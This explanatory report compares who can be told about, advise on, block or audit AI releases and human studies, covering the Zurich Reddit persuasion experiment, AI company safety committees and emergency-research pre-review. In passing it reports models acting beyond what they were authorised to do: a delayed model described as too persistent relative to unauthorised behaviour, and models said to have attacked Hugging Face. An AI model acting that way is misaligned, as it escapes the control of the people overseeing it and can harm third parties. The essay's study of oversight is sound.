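People who review a study or a release can hold four separate powers: to be told about the plan before it starts, to advise on it, to block it, and to audit it afterwards. A reviewer can prevent an experiment only if she learns about it in time and has the power to block it. Companies and universities tend to call all four powers "oversight", but a body can have one without the others. For example, an auditor may read every record of a release that she could not have stopped, and a safety board may have a veto over releases but never be told about them.

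The table compares the formal powers of the main bodies.

| Body | Told beforehand? | Can advise? | Can block? | Can audit afterwards? | Who chooses its members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ethics board under the Common Rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it can suspend a study | The institution |
| University of Zurich's faculty ethics committee, 2024–25 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, after a complaint | The faculty |
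| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, within the company | OpenAI's leadership |
| Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to OpenAI | Yes, it can demand reports | The board |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the company | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Yes | Yes | Yes, by rejecting a safety case | Unclear | Google |
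| Microsoft's executive officers for AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Microsoft |
| Government AI institutes | If the company gives access | Yes | No | If the company gives access | Governments |
| Evaluators embedded in a laboratory | Within agreed limits | Yes | No | Within agreed limits | Their own organisations, which the laboratory selects |
| Outside auditors | Not usually | In their reports | No | Yes | Usually the company that hires them |

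### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

According to the draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the system randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, AI models were given only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first guessed the writer's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. In the third condition, the replies came from a model trained on past comments that had won deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, used a model to choose the best in a knockout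 tournament, and published the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts, then discarded every post that had since been deleted, which left 478. Personalised replies won a delta 18.0% of the time, generic replies 16.8%, replies in the forum's own style 9.0%, and human comments 2.7%.

The comparison that makes AI look about six times as persuasive as people has several weaknesses. The researchers randomised posts among the three AI conditions, not between AI and humans. The AI also posted the best of 16 drafts, which few human commenters do, and deletions removed 55% of the posts from the analysis. The comparison between personalised and generic replies is fairer. They differed by about one percentage point, well within the margin of error, so the most intrusive part of the study, guessing strangers' ethnicity and politics from their old posts,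 had no clear benefit.

The draft does not mention that the accounts used invented identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that these included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The false identities made the deception much worse, since other people may have responded to a supposed rape victim by describing their own experiences. They also damaged the science. If a reader changed her mind because she trusted a survivor's testimony, the experiment measured the effect of a false biography as well as the quality of an argument.

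The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in late April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the study. They argued that telling people about the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule.

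The researchers were right about the study's importance. People who know they are in a persuasion experiment may argue differently, and malicious groups won't announce their bots. But the researchers could have asked the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. They could also have done what OpenAI had done, which was to test persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without experimenting on its members. A test on old posts is less realistic, but it doesn't lead anyone to confide in a bot posing as a survivor.

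Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum, which depends on its members believing they are talking to people. An ethics board that checks only the risk to each participant could easily miss harm to the forum.

### Advice that did not bind

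The draft paper also said the study was "approved by the University of Zurich's Ethics Committee". The university later described something weaker than approval. In April 2024, the ethics committee of its Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had assessed a project of four studies. It told the researchers that the Reddit study was exceptionally challenging and that they should justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

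The researchers broke the platform's rules and did not tell participants about the experiment until it was over. They could do so because the committee's assessments were only recommendations, and the university's regulations made the researchers responsible for the project. Swiss federal law requires binding approval for research on diseases and on the human body, but not for a study of online arguments.

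According to the moderators, the researchers also switched from the arguments they had planned, which were based on people's values, to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. An American board with authority over the study would have had to approve that change in advance.

The university investigated after the moderators complained, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. But in its first response, quoted by Retraction Watch, the university said that the study yielded important insights, that the risks were "minimal", and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. After a public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. The university promised to investigate in detail and to review how it assesses such projects, and the ethics committee said it would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments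 on them. The university doesn't appear to have published the wider investigation's findings.

Talking to the communities first would be an improvement, because the moderators would almost certainly have objected. Stricter review would make little difference unless the committee's advice became binding, because the committee had already identified the main problems and the researchers went ahead anyway.

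A journal editor who read the word "approved" in the draft would reasonably have assumed that someone who could have refused the study had agreed to it. Editors could avoid this mistake by asking for the committee's letter and checking whether its conditions were binding.

### OpenAI's chain of command

Like the Zurich committee, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee makes every final decision about a release and can accept whatever risk remains. The leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, and can reappoint members after their one-year terms. The leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group can't hold up a release by refusing to make a recommendation.

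The group still has some influence. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group makes the final decision. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary, with some limits for highly sensitive information. A chief executive who overruled the group would therefore leave a record that staff could ask about, which is a deterrent, but a weak one compared with the revenue from a major launch.

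The board is above the leadership. In a report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the board's Safety and Security Committee "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". Two months later, version 2 described a smaller role for the committee, which could review decisions and demand information, while the full board could reverse a decision or impose a different one. These descriptions are compatible if the committee acts with the board's authority, but they don't make clear whose refusal is final, which an employee trying to stop a launch would want to know.

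The committee's independence depends on the company's unusual structure. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business and alone can appoint and remove its directors, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. The committee is part of the Foundation's board. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the business's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

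The commitment gives the committee a chair with no seat on the board of the company that sells the models. But a minimum of two directors without such a seat is low. The other directors can sit on both boards, so largely the same people could approve a business plan that depends on a launch and then decide whether the launch is safe.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often the committee has used its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays until the company had put certain protections in place, but he wouldn't say whether it had ever done so. Confidentiality is understandable while a launch is pending but harder to justify a year later. Publishing only an annual count of delays and refusals would reveal very little about the models.

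The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra leaves the same uncertainty. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" because OpenAI had to balance persistence against unauthorised behaviour. This is good evidence that employees without a formal veto can affect a release. It doesn't show whether the advisory group recommended the delay, whether the leadership wanted to go ahead, or whether the committee had to intervene.

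In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its decisions at each stage of development "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. This is a weak safeguard because "may" doesn't commit OpenAI to a review. Version 2 gives the group a role in every release that the framework covers, so showing the group only some of them now would be a step backwards.

The chain of command could also change when OpenAI finishes rewriting the framework. Under the current rules, the advisory group reviews proposed changes and the leadership decides on them, so the leadership can change the limits on its own power unless the board objects.

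### Whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team

The advisory group can judge only the evidence that staff give it. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which produced much of that evidence. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, OpenAI broke up the team at the end of July, a few weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) repeated the claim.

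Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson also said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin had first published the story without asking OpenAI for comment, which she acknowledged was a mistake. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by the time of her August 18 update.

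Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle biological risk and cyber risk separately. They disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists under this arrangement.

Under the new arrangement, a specialist who works alongside the cybersecurity researchers may hear about a dangerous result sooner. But Constantin points out the risk that no single team sees the results from every area. If a model is slightly below the thresholds for both hacking and self-improvement, two specialists could each report that their own area was fine, even though the combination is more worrying than either result suggests. Jain could combine the two findings, but she also runs the wider safety operation and has less time to do this than a dedicated team would.

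The preparedness team never had a veto, so the reorganisation didn't remove one, but it may have weakened the information that reaches the people who have a veto.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee in charge of the policy, to approve the release of its most capable models, so either could refuse. The later version also lets senior leaders or the board veto large advances in capability. The officer is in a stronger position than OpenAI's advisory group but is still an employee of the company.

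One unusual safeguard at Anthropic is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic designed the Trust to elect a majority of the company's board. The trustees don't approve individual releases. They could change who sits on the board if they thought the leadership was reckless, but this would take far longer than a launch. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

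At Google DeepMind, internal councils of senior staff review the plans for a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level. The responsible body must find the safety case adequate before an outside release, so it can block the release by rejecting the safety case. Google picks the members, and its framework does not reserve a place for anyone from outside the company.

Microsoft's framework for its most capable models, published in February 2025, gives the final decision to executive officers responsible for AI governance, or to people they delegate. Staff must first make a written case that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Requiring a case is better than approving a model because nobody objected, but the officers who judge it work for a company that sells AI.

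At all four companies, insiders ordinarily decide whether to release a model. The companies differ in who can overrule them, and only OpenAI has publicly described a board committee with specific authority to delay a release.

### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a Deployment Safety Board, with representatives from both companies, that was supposed to approve the release of their most capable models. In late 2022, Microsoft tried an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it.

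Kevin Roose reported the tests in the New York Times in June 2024, based on an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, but said the board approved them later.

OpenAI's directors weren't told either. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, Keach Hagey writes that one independent director learned about the missing approval from an employee in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

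The test was small, and no public evidence shows that it seriously hurt anyone. But the joint board did not stop it, despite having the power to block it, because Microsoft could start without the board's approval. The companies could have prevented this fairly easily by keeping the model technically locked until the board had recorded its approval, much as banks require two people to authorise a large transfer. Later approval was no substitute, because the people in India had already used the model and the board was judging a test that had apparently gone well.

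### Checks from outside the companies

Government institutes test many of the most advanced models before release. OpenAI promised to give outside testers of Astra guidance and security measures for handling the riskier features, according to Help Net Security. Institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute have expertise that few other outsiders have, and some can use classified knowledge. But the British institute isn't a regulator. If it found a serious danger, it could warn the company and ministers, but the company could still legally release the model.

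In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed evaluators in their laboratories, who should see problems that a short test from outside would miss. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four organisations, none of which gets a veto. Their influence comes from what they can publish, so it is crucial that a company can't suppress a finding for being embarrassing.

Illinois's audit law requires companies to undergo outside audits, and California's register of AI auditors should make it easier to find out who conducts them. These steps are useful, since a company that can choose whether to be audited can skip the audit in a bad year. But requiring an audit doesn't give the auditor the power to block a release. An auditor might establish in March that a company broke its own rules in January, by which time the model has already reached millions of users.

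The White House accord of September is voluntary, so a company that ignored a damning report from its outside auditor would go back on its commitment but would not break the law.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Under the European Union's AI Act, it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can use this power to stop a release, but is more likely to use it after a model is on the market. OpenAI's compliance framework makes the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing serious risks under the European rules, but that board is also part of the company.

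None of the outside evaluators or auditors can stop a release on their own authority. A regulator is the only outside body that clearly can, but it would usually act late.

### Independence and knowledge

Insiders know more about a model than outside reviewers do, which is the usual argument for internal review. An OpenAI researcher who has watched a model for two months knows which test results look strange, which safeguards failed last time, and whom to ask. Such researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. An outsider with ten days and a list of permitted questions would have been less likely to notice that a model was slightly too persistent.

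But the same researcher may own shares in the company, report to someone who wants the launch, and have spent a year building the model. When a safety score is ambiguous, even honest people can sincerely prefer the interpretation that suits them. OpenAI showed how easily this can happen when it favored user ratings over testers' unease in the GPT-4o launch.

Outside evaluators have fewer reasons to want a launch, but they depend on the company for access. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may worry that the company will invite someone else next time. Long contracts that forbid the company to cancel over a finding would help, as would funding from a source other than the company.

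Ethics boards have conflicts of interest too. A university gains grants and prestige from its researchers' work, and board members often review colleagues they know. The Common Rule bars a member with a conflicting interest from voting on a project, but it doesn't remove the university's own interest in the project's success. The University of Zurich had an obvious interest when it judged whether its own researchers' results were too valuable to suppress.

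Commercial boards have a different conflict of interest. They charge fees to the researchers and companies whose studies they review, so a board that refuses too often could lose customers to one that approves more readily. But they also have full-time staff, review many more studies than most universities do, and don't review their own colleagues' work. WCG, which reviewed the MIT and OpenAI trial, and Advarra, which reviewed the Active Site trial, are both commercial boards, though that doesn't mean either was lenient.

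The US Government Accountability Office tested this danger by submitting a fictitious study of a surgical gel to three commercial boards, and described the results to Congress in 2009. Two boards rejected the study as too risky, and the third, Coast IRB, approved it. The test is old, and three boards are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but it shows why the choice of reviewer matters, since an applicant needs only one approval. If each board had a one-in-three chance of wrongly approving a dangerous study, an applicant willing to try three boards would have about a 70% chance of getting it through.

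AI laboratories can also choose their own evaluators. Requiring applicants to disclose earlier refusals would help in both cases, and so would assigning reviewers instead of letting applicants choose them.

An outside reviewer with a full veto over releases may refuse whenever she is unsure, even if the new version fixes a fault that is hurting people now, because she neither gains from a launch nor loses from a delay. A more limited power would avoid much of this problem. The reviewer could hold a release for, say, ten days, after which the board would have to accept her objection or overrule her in writing, with the directors who overruled her signing their reasons. The company would still make the final decision, but only after she had seen the evidence.

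## Pre-approved protocols in emergency health research

Medical researchers who study epidemics sometimes have most of a study plan reviewed in advance, because an outbreak can end before an ordinary ethics board finishes its review. They write a generic protocol, a study plan that the board reviews before anyone knows where or when the outbreak will come. When it comes, the board does a change review, which covers only what differs from the generic protocol. A reviewer who has ten days to object to a plan will get much further if she has already read most of it.

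For a long time, many outbreak studies may have had no ethics review. *Innovations in research ethics governance in humanitarian settings* (Schopper, Dawson and colleagues, 2015) cites a survey of 34 research projects on Ebola and the related Marburg virus, published between 1999 and 2007. Researchers sought individual consent in 15 of them, and only three reports mentioned ethics review.

### The method at Médecins Sans Frontières

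Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a humanitarian medical organisation, set up an independent ethics board in 2001. Its staff still often did research in emergencies before showing the board a draft paper. By then, the board could comment on the draft but couldn't approve the study. *Research Ethics Review in Humanitarian Contexts* (Schopper, Upshur and colleagues, 2009) reports that 12 of the 70 studies submitted from 2006 to 2008 arrived too late for approval.

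In 2008, MSF and the board agreed on a different procedure. Researchers choose a topic for the next emergency and submit a generic protocol, which the full board can examine without time pressure. Once they know the location, they add the local details and send the final version to MSF's board and to the local ethics committee or authorities. If the chair decides that a quick review is enough, the chair and two other members promise a decision within 48 hours. Any member can challenge that decision and send the protocol to the full board, whose members should respond within another 24 hours.

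By comparison, MSF's board took an average of 12 weeks to give ordinary approval between 2010 and 2013, including the time researchers spent on their replies. But the 48-hour promise applies only to MSF's board, and researchers still need approval from the national authorities, who may take much longer.

MSF first used the procedure for meningitis, which suited it because epidemics return regularly to parts of Africa. Researchers could predict the disease and the research question, but not the district. The two accounts of the study differ, with the 2009 paper mentioning treatment and the 2015 paper describing an assessment of rapid diagnostic tests. For a test, a generic protocol could specify how to take samples, which laboratory method to compare the results with, and how many patients to enrol. The change review could then cover whether the chosen clinic has a suitable laboratory, which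 languages the consent form needs, and who can consent for an unconscious child.

Schopper and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the meningitis study caused no reported harm and that the procedure had helped researchers respond in time. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since they don't say how many days the review took. By then the board had applied the procedure only once more, to a study of how communities understood and dealt with Ebola.

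MSF could have used the method for Ebola treatment much earlier. In 2010, the board suggested that MSF prepare a generic protocol for research on supportive care in the next large outbreak, perhaps with help from health workers who had survived the disease. MSF had not done so when Ebola broke out in West Africa. The board had also suggested having the protocol reviewed in advance in countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Gabon and Uganda. Those countries were a sensible choice given past outbreaks, but the worst-hit countries turned out to be Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

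### Why experts preferred "pre-review" to "pre-approval"

In March 2018, the World Health Organization (WHO) and an African research network held a workshop on ethics review during outbreaks. Its 51 participants came from 29 countries and mostly represented national ethics committees. *Ethics preparedness* (Saxena, Horby and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants first discussed "pre-approval" but objected to the word because it suggested a final decision.

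A generic protocol leaves out who will be enrolled, what care they would otherwise receive, and what dangers they face locally. A drug that can cause breathing trouble might be an acceptable risk in a hospital with ventilators but not in a tent without them. The participants therefore preferred "pre-review", in which a committee gives advice in advance but decides only when it has the final protocol. They considered and rejected "conditional approval".

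The distinction has practical consequences, because a researcher who believes she already has approval may treat the local review as a formality.

The workshop recommended that each country adopt a written procedure for emergency review. A standing subcommittee of trained volunteers would review the studies, and the procedure would state in advance when the subcommittee takes over. It would also sort studies by risk, so that the most dangerous got the most scrutiny. The workshop also recommended agreed terminology, consultation between countries, and contact with public health authorities. Researchers could submit a preliminary plan for sharing data and samples, as long as they supplied a full one by a set date.

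Saxena and colleagues found few published examples of pre-review and acknowledged that nobody had yet established whether it helps research start sooner. The participants' support deserves some weight because they had first-hand experience of epidemics, but it was a judgment about what should work.

### The WHO committee during the Ebola epidemic

In the best-measured case of fast review, WHO's ethics committee reviewed 24 new Ebola protocols and 22 amendments during the epidemic, between August 2014 and April 2016. *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies* (Alirol, Kuesel and colleagues, 2017) describes how the committee sped up. The committee normally meets once a month. For Ebola, it formed a subcommittee of volunteers who could meet at short notice, held many extra teleconferences, and began reading applications before all the documents had arrived.

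For WHO-supported studies, the committee took an average of six working days to reach a first decision. Final approval took 15 working days on average and 32 at most. Studies that went to the full committee took almost 19 working days.

The committee often couldn't approve a protocol immediately, mostly for reasons that had little to do with Ebola. Trials of the same vaccine had different rules on contraception and follow-up visits. Some applications didn't justify the dose, and some consent forms were full of scientific and legal jargon. At least eight of the 24 new protocols didn't make clear what local researchers would do. The WHO staff responsible for the studies took about seven working days on average to answer the committee's questions, slightly longer than the committee had taken to ask them.

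The best argument for generic protocols is probably that a committee could have found an unreadable consent form or a missing follow-up plan years before the epidemic, and the researchers could have fixed it without patients dying in the meantime.

Other delays would have been harder to prevent. The committee sometimes had to ask for safety data because a trial's scientific reviewers or monitoring board hadn't shown in their reports that they had considered everything relevant. Many trials also needed approval from several ethics committees, which occasionally disagreed. The committees explored combining their reviews but mostly found that this wasn't feasible.

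### Studies that waited for a pandemic

After the 2009 influenza pandemic, British researchers prepared several studies and left them dormant until the next pandemic. One example is the Clinical Characterisation Protocol, which WHO developed with ISARIC, an international network for research on severe infections. It describes how hospitals should collect data on patients with a dangerous new disease without changing their treatment.

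WHO's ethics committee approved the protocol on April 25, 2013, according to *Liver injury in hospitalized patients with COVID-19*. Britain activated its version for the new coronavirus on January 17, 2020, as *Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug use and outcomes of COVID-19* reports. That was less than three weeks after WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan. By June 2022, the international database held records on more than 900,000 hospital patients in 64 countries.

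Hospitals still needed approval from their own committees. Judging by the reference numbers, the English committee approved the study in 2013 but the Scottish committee did not until 2020, so it was not fully ready even within Britain.

In the United States, the University of Nebraska Medical Center adapted the same protocol in 2020. Its staff changed the documents to fit local law, the institution's rules and a well-equipped teaching hospital. *Advanced Preparation Makes Research in Emergencies and Isolation Care Possible* estimates that the existing materials saved "at least several days", partly because the protocol's documented history simplified the scientific review. That saving is useful at the start of a pandemic, but modest compared with the years of preparation.

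The ISARIC protocol was also easy to review in advance. Patients received the same treatment whether or not they joined, so the main risks came from the use of their records. A committee could judge those risks in 2013 without knowing which virus would cause the next outbreak, though it could not have done the same for a trial of a drug that did not yet exist.

### RECOVERY and master protocols

RECOVERY, the British trial of treatments for hospital patients with COVID-19, started quickly without a dormant protocol. The researchers enrolled their first patient nine days after conceiving the study, according to *Pandemic preparedness and responsiveness of research review committees*. Those nine days also had to cover trial design and hospital preparations, so the ethics review can have taken about a week at most.

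The RECOVERY trial used a master protocol, which lets researchers test several treatments within one continuing trial. The protocol fixes the parts common to all treatments, such as who can join, how a computer randomly assigns patients, and which outcomes are measured. Researchers can then add a treatment by amending the protocol. They added the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine soon after RECOVERY began and dropped it in June 2020, when the results showed no benefit.

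This design also needs fewer patients. Suppose researchers want to test four drugs on 1,000 people each. Four separate trials, each with its own control group of 1,000, would need 8,000 people, while a single trial with one shared control group of 1,000 would need 5,000.

When researchers submit an amendment to add a treatment, the ethics board normally sees the reasons for testing it, the dose, the known side effects and which patients shouldn't receive it, along with the revised consent form and any extra safety checks. The board doesn't have to examine the randomisation or the main outcome again unless the amendment changes them. Researchers usually submit an amendment to drop a treatment too, but they can stop giving it at once if patients are in danger.

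The change review is quick only if the new treatment fits the existing plan. A common steroid with decades of safety data fits into a trial of hospital patients. A new vaccine for healthy children would involve different risks and participants, so the board should treat it as a new study even if the researchers call it an amendment. The board should also reread the whole consent form from time to time, because a form that was clear with two treatments can become unreadable with six.

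Researchers in Kenya tried a similar approach during the COVID-19 pandemic. They wrote protocols that covered many questions, hoping to get later changes approved faster. Amendments took eight weeks and new protocols took 11, so the approach may have saved about three weeks. Eight weeks is still a long time in an epidemic, and part of the difference could be because the amendments involved simpler questions.

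### Delays that a ready protocol did not remove

*Regulator experiences of trials during Ebola epidemics* reports that committee representatives in the Democratic Republic of the Congo described much faster reviews. *EBOVAC-Salone* describes a vaccine trial in Sierra Leone that needed approval from a British university, the national ethics committee and the national drug regulator. The table compares these times with those from WHO, Kenya and a study of mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox.

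| Reviewers | What they reviewed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| WHO committee, 2014–16 | New Ebola protocols | 15 working days on average |
| Sierra Leone's authorities, 2014–15 | Ebola studies | Most within a month |
| Kinshasa School of Public Health, 2017 | Ebola-related protocols | 1–2 days, down from 30 |
| Congo's national ethics committee, 2017–18 | Ebola-related protocols | 14 days, down from 30 |
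| Kenyan reviewers, COVID-19 | New protocols | 11 weeks overall |
| Kenyan reviewers, COVID-19 | Amendments | 8 weeks overall |
| Ten African countries, mpox, 2024–25 | National versions of one protocol | 21–76 days |

These figures don't measure quite the same thing. For Sierra Leone, the Kenyan paper cites an overall review time of 12 weeks at best, which probably includes steps that the one-month figure leaves out. The Kinshasa reviewers reported their own times, and a decision in one or two days doesn't show how carefully they read the protocols.

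The mpox study is the most useful test because the researchers had a common protocol ready early. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention wanted to survey more than 23,000 people about the social and behavioural causes of the disease. *Ethical approval processes for research during public health emergencies in Africa* (Fallah, Ilesanmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team finished the protocol and ten national versions within a month of setting up its emergency structure. The median national review then took more than five weeks.

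Approval took longest in Rwanda, at 76 days, but the committee there gave feedback within two weeks. The researchers presented the study there on December 7 and resubmitted it seven weeks later, on January 25. Approval came 17 days after that.

Elsewhere, paperwork caused much of the delay. The Democratic Republic of the Congo required payment and a separate registration, Uganda required two layers of approval, and in Burundi the researchers couldn't start without a statistical visa. Nigeria's committee didn't acknowledge the first email. The researchers also applied to the countries at different times, so the last approval came more than nine months after the first application.

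Fallah and colleagues credit "pre-approved adaptive protocols" with helping the study adapt quickly. Their table gives little support for this. The protocol needed 76 days of review in one country, so it can hardly be called pre-approved there.

The same countries could move much faster. Rwanda began a Marburg vaccine trial ten days after its 2024 outbreak started, only weeks before the slow mpox review. Uganda began an Ebola vaccine trial three days after it declared an outbreak in 2025, with doses and protocols already in place. A vaccine trial is riskier than a survey, so risk can't explain the difference. More likely, ministers, researchers and reviewers treated the vaccine trials as urgent and had rehearsed what to do.

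### What reviewers kept and what they gave up

Alirol and colleagues say that WHO's committee found no shortcuts and examined Ebola studies as thoroughly as any others, but they also describe compromises over who the trials included. The committee asked researchers to include children and pregnant women unless data showed that the treatment would probably be more dangerous than ordinary care. Around 90% of infected pregnant women had died in earlier outbreaks, so they stood to gain a great deal from an effective treatment. When researchers excluded these groups without such data, the committee still let the trials proceed rather than delay them for everyone else.

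That choice was defensible, but some of the people at greatest risk got neither the experimental treatment nor evidence about whether it would suit them. Haste was one cause, but researchers also often exclude pregnant women from ordinary trials and may have worried about legal liability. The committee also approved studies after researchers promised to settle later who would own leftover samples. Its Ebola subcommittee had no lay member, the person most likely to notice that a consent form made no sense to a patient.

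For *The Challenge of Timely, Responsive and Rigorous Ethics Review of Disaster Research*, Hunt, Tansey and colleagues (2016) interviewed 15 people from 13 committees that had reviewed disaster research, and heard a similar defence. Many said they changed the procedure but kept the same level of scrutiny, or raised it because disaster victims were vulnerable. One spoke of resisting the "pressure of urgency". Another said her committee had withstood pressure to approve a vaccine trial. Two said that researchers in a hurry sometimes submitted badly prepared protocols.

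These are reviewers' opinions about their own work. Hunt and colleagues did not measure how many problems the committees missed or what happened to participants. Two committees had policies for reviewing generic protocols, but neither had yet completed the second stage after a disaster, and the interviewees described no plans to assess the results.

One committee gave an opinion within days so that researchers could start, then held a full review as soon as it could meet. This is riskier than MSF's method because people may join the study before the full review.

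Later research has not filled the gap. *Addressing challenges for clinical research responses to emerging epidemics and pandemics* (Sigfrid, Maskell and colleagues, 2020) examined 76 articles, many of which recommended pre-approved protocols, and found that nobody had formally evaluated any of the proposed solutions. *A scoping review of ethics review processes during public health emergencies* (Orievulu, Hinga and colleagues, 2024) looked for work on African experience and found only nine articles that met its criteria. *Human Research Protections during Emergencies* (Sauer, Singleton and colleagues, 2026) found 14 articles worldwide, four of them empirical. It too recommends pre-approved protocols and calls for research on whether they work.

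Fast review may therefore be as safe as ordinary review, but the evidence can't show it. Committees could find out with fairly little effort by having a second group of reviewers take a random sample of protocols that had fast approval, read them at the normal pace without knowing the outcome, and count the serious problems the first group missed. They would need to do the same with protocols from ordinary review, which also misses problems.

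### What made fast review possible

Narrow scope probably helped most. The ISARIC protocol did not change patients' treatment, and the meningitis study addressed a question that researchers had worked out in advance. MSF's board later planned to examine standard surveys of vaccination, nutrition and mortality once and then exempt them from further review under certain conditions. If researchers added or removed a single question, the survey would no longer be standard and would need review. Surveys on sexual activity, illegal behaviour or mental health could never be exempt. These strict limits are inconvenient, but they make it clear when the earlier review no longer applies.

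Reviewers also worked faster when they already knew the procedure. WHO's committee had rules for accelerated review before Ebola, and it briefed its members on the drugs and vaccines they were likely to see. Sauer and colleagues describe an American arrangement in which one board reviewed COVID-19 studies for several hospitals and gave approval within 72 hours. Its staff used short checklists and held regular exercises between emergencies.

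The local check was often the slowest part, but it covered what a generic protocol couldn't, such as when and how to tell patients about a trial. During the Ebola epidemic, many people in West Africa distrusted foreign medical teams, and some patients first heard about a trial from staff in protective suits when they were already gravely ill. WHO's committee suggested talking to patients earlier, while they waited for a diagnosis.

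Finally, WHO declared the Ebola emergency in August 2014 and ended it in March 2016, so the committee had a clear reason to prioritize certain studies for a limited time. One study that Sauer and colleagues discuss found that American boards reviewed more protocols faster during the COVID-19 pandemic largely because their staff put in extra work. Saxena and colleagues say it's unclear how long committees can keep up such a pace. If every study counted as urgent, committees would also have no ordinary work to postpone.

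## Pre-approval for AI studies and releases

AI companies change their products all year, so pre-approval for AI has to work as a routine. It cannot depend on reviewers putting their other work aside for a few months, as they might in an epidemic. Universities, regulators and companies already use several pre-approval routes that work this way. In each, someone reviews a plan or a product thoroughly once, and later work gets a quicker check unless it falls outside the original review.

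| Route | What gets approved in advance | What reopens review | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| University umbrella protocol | A family of similar low-risk studies | A procedure, risk or group of participants outside the family | The ethics board |
| US predetermined change control plan | Listed changes to a medical device, and the tests each must pass | A change that isn't listed, or a failed test | The manufacturer, whose records the FDA can inspect |
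| EU real-world test plan | One test of a high-risk AI system, for up to six months | A serious incident, or a wish to run longer | A national authority |
| EU similar-model rule | An earlier model that serves as a safe reference | Signs that the new model is riskier, or that the reference was not safe | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office |
| OpenAI's automated evaluations | Tests, warning scores and reusable safeguards | A high score, or a new feature that existing reports don't cover | OpenAI's staff and its Safety Advisory Group |

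### Umbrella protocols

Universities use the name "umbrella protocol" for two different arrangements. One covers a grant awarded before the researchers have worked out how they will involve people. Under the Common Rule (45 CFR 46.118), a federal funder can make such an award, but the researchers can't involve anyone until the review board has approved the actual study. This lets the grant start on time but doesn't shorten the review.

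The other arrangement covers a family of similar studies. A psychology laboratory that runs thirty short surveys a year might ask its board to approve one protocol for all surveys that involve only adults, take no more than half an hour, use no deception and keep to a list of topics. A new survey within those limits may then need only a brief amendment. The Common Rule also lets a single experienced reviewer approve minor changes to an approved study, though it doesn't define "minor".

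For a chatbot study, the limits would also have to cover how the chatbot behaves, because the board can't read its answers in advance.

### Planned changes to medical devices

The FDA's predetermined change control plans are the most detailed of these arrangements. Congress authorised them in December 2022. Without such a plan, the maker of an AI-based device may need the agency's permission each time retraining the software significantly changes how the device works.

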